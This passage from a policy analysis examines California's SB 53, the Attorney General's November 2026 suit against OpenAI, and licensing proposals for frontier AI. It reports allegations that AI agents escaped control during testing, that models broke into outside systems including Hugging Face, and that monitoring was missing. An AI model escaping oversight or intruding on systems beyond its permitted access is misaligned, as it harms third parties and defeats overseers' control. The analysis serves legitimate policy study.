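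A company can also put its precise promises in a document outside its legal compliance framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. One good reason to do this is to try out an ambitious rule without being sued over every lapse. But a reader who sees a firm promise then has to find out whether the law applies to it.

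Under California's SB 53, a company cannot leave thresholds or internal use out of its framework altogether, because the law lists them among the subjects a framework must address. The company must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. A company under pressure could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons weeks later without missing the deadline.

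It is too early to tell how much the law has made frameworks vaguer. Some had become less precise before it took effect, and Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The fines alone should not change much. In the earlier example, the total cost of getting caught had to reach about $333 million to deter a breach. A single fine of $1 million is a small fraction of that, so most of the deterrence would have to come from publicity, the evidence a lawsuit can uncover, and the possibility of being fined for many violations.

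GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's basic design. Companies hold much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them choose their safety practices, and it produces evidence that governments can use to check their claims and write better rules later. This is a reasonable start, but it depends on companies making claims that someone can check. Lawmakers could require each framework to name a threshold, a safeguard, a gate and a way to measure whether the safeguard works, so that a vague framework would break the law even if the company followed it fully.

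### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also used older laws that do not depend on a safety framework. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, mainly accuses OpenAI of endangering and misleading the public. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it was failing to follow its own internal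 policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and says the company replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the public record omits about two-thirds of the incidents OpenAI knew about.

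OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His objection about unequal treatment has some basis, because other companies' models also broke into outside systems. But it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI described its oversight inaccurately, which depends on what OpenAI told people and what it was doing at the time.

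The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a company's public statements about safety can create liability even if no AI law requires the company to make them. This gives the state a second way to enforce promises, which covers blog posts and system cards as well as frameworks. It has the same side effect, since a company that says less about its safeguards gives the state fewer statements to enforce.

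Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes instead counted violations by the number of people a company misled. With a million people, the maximum would be $5 billion. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations.

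A court order could affect oversight more than any of these payments. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, meaning remove the danger to the public. A judge who agreed could, for example, forbid OpenAI to run cybersecurity tests without working monitors. But nuisance law is untested in this kind of case and has had mixed results in other California cases. A state appeals court upheld its use against former makers of lead paint in 2017, while a trial judge rejected it against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

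The case is at its earliest stage, and the state has yet to prove its allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, but no report of a hearing or ruling had appeared by early December. Much of the state's evidence about the break-in probably comes from OpenAI's disclosures.

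### Approval before operation

Nuclear power is regulated more strictly. In the United States, the owner of a new reactor built under a combined construction and operating licence may not load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. These criteria are set before the plant is finished, and the commission can refuse to let the reactor start if the plant does not meet them. In August 2022, the commission found that the third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia met its criteria, and commercial operation began almost a year later.

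Regulators can write such criteria because they know in detail how a reactor should behave. Nobody can write similar criteria for the overall risk from a new AI model, and a licence based on a poor test might reassure people without making them safer. A regulator, like an outside evaluator, could more easily check particular facts, such as whether monitors receive a model's output. Licensing would also add delays and could favour large companies that can afford the paperwork.

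California nearly adopted a limited version in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have security protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down fully before training any of the largest models. Developers would not have needed a regulator's approval to start training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without sufficiently considering whether people would use the model in high-risk settings.

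In 2026 both Newsom and OpenAI moved closer to rules of this kind. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation, a year after opposing the law. In September Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other requires auditors to register from 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither bill requires developers to undergo an audit.

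Newsom's administration proposed much more on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations for state standards, mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Testing during training could let inspectors find a missing monitor before a model became more capable, but the company could keep training the model unless the law also required it to pause until it had fixed the problem.

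These are still recommendations. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the January after the governor signs them, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. Lawmakers could bring it into force sooner with a two-thirds vote. Moses also expects a challenge from the US Department of Justice, which has a task force aimed at state AI laws.
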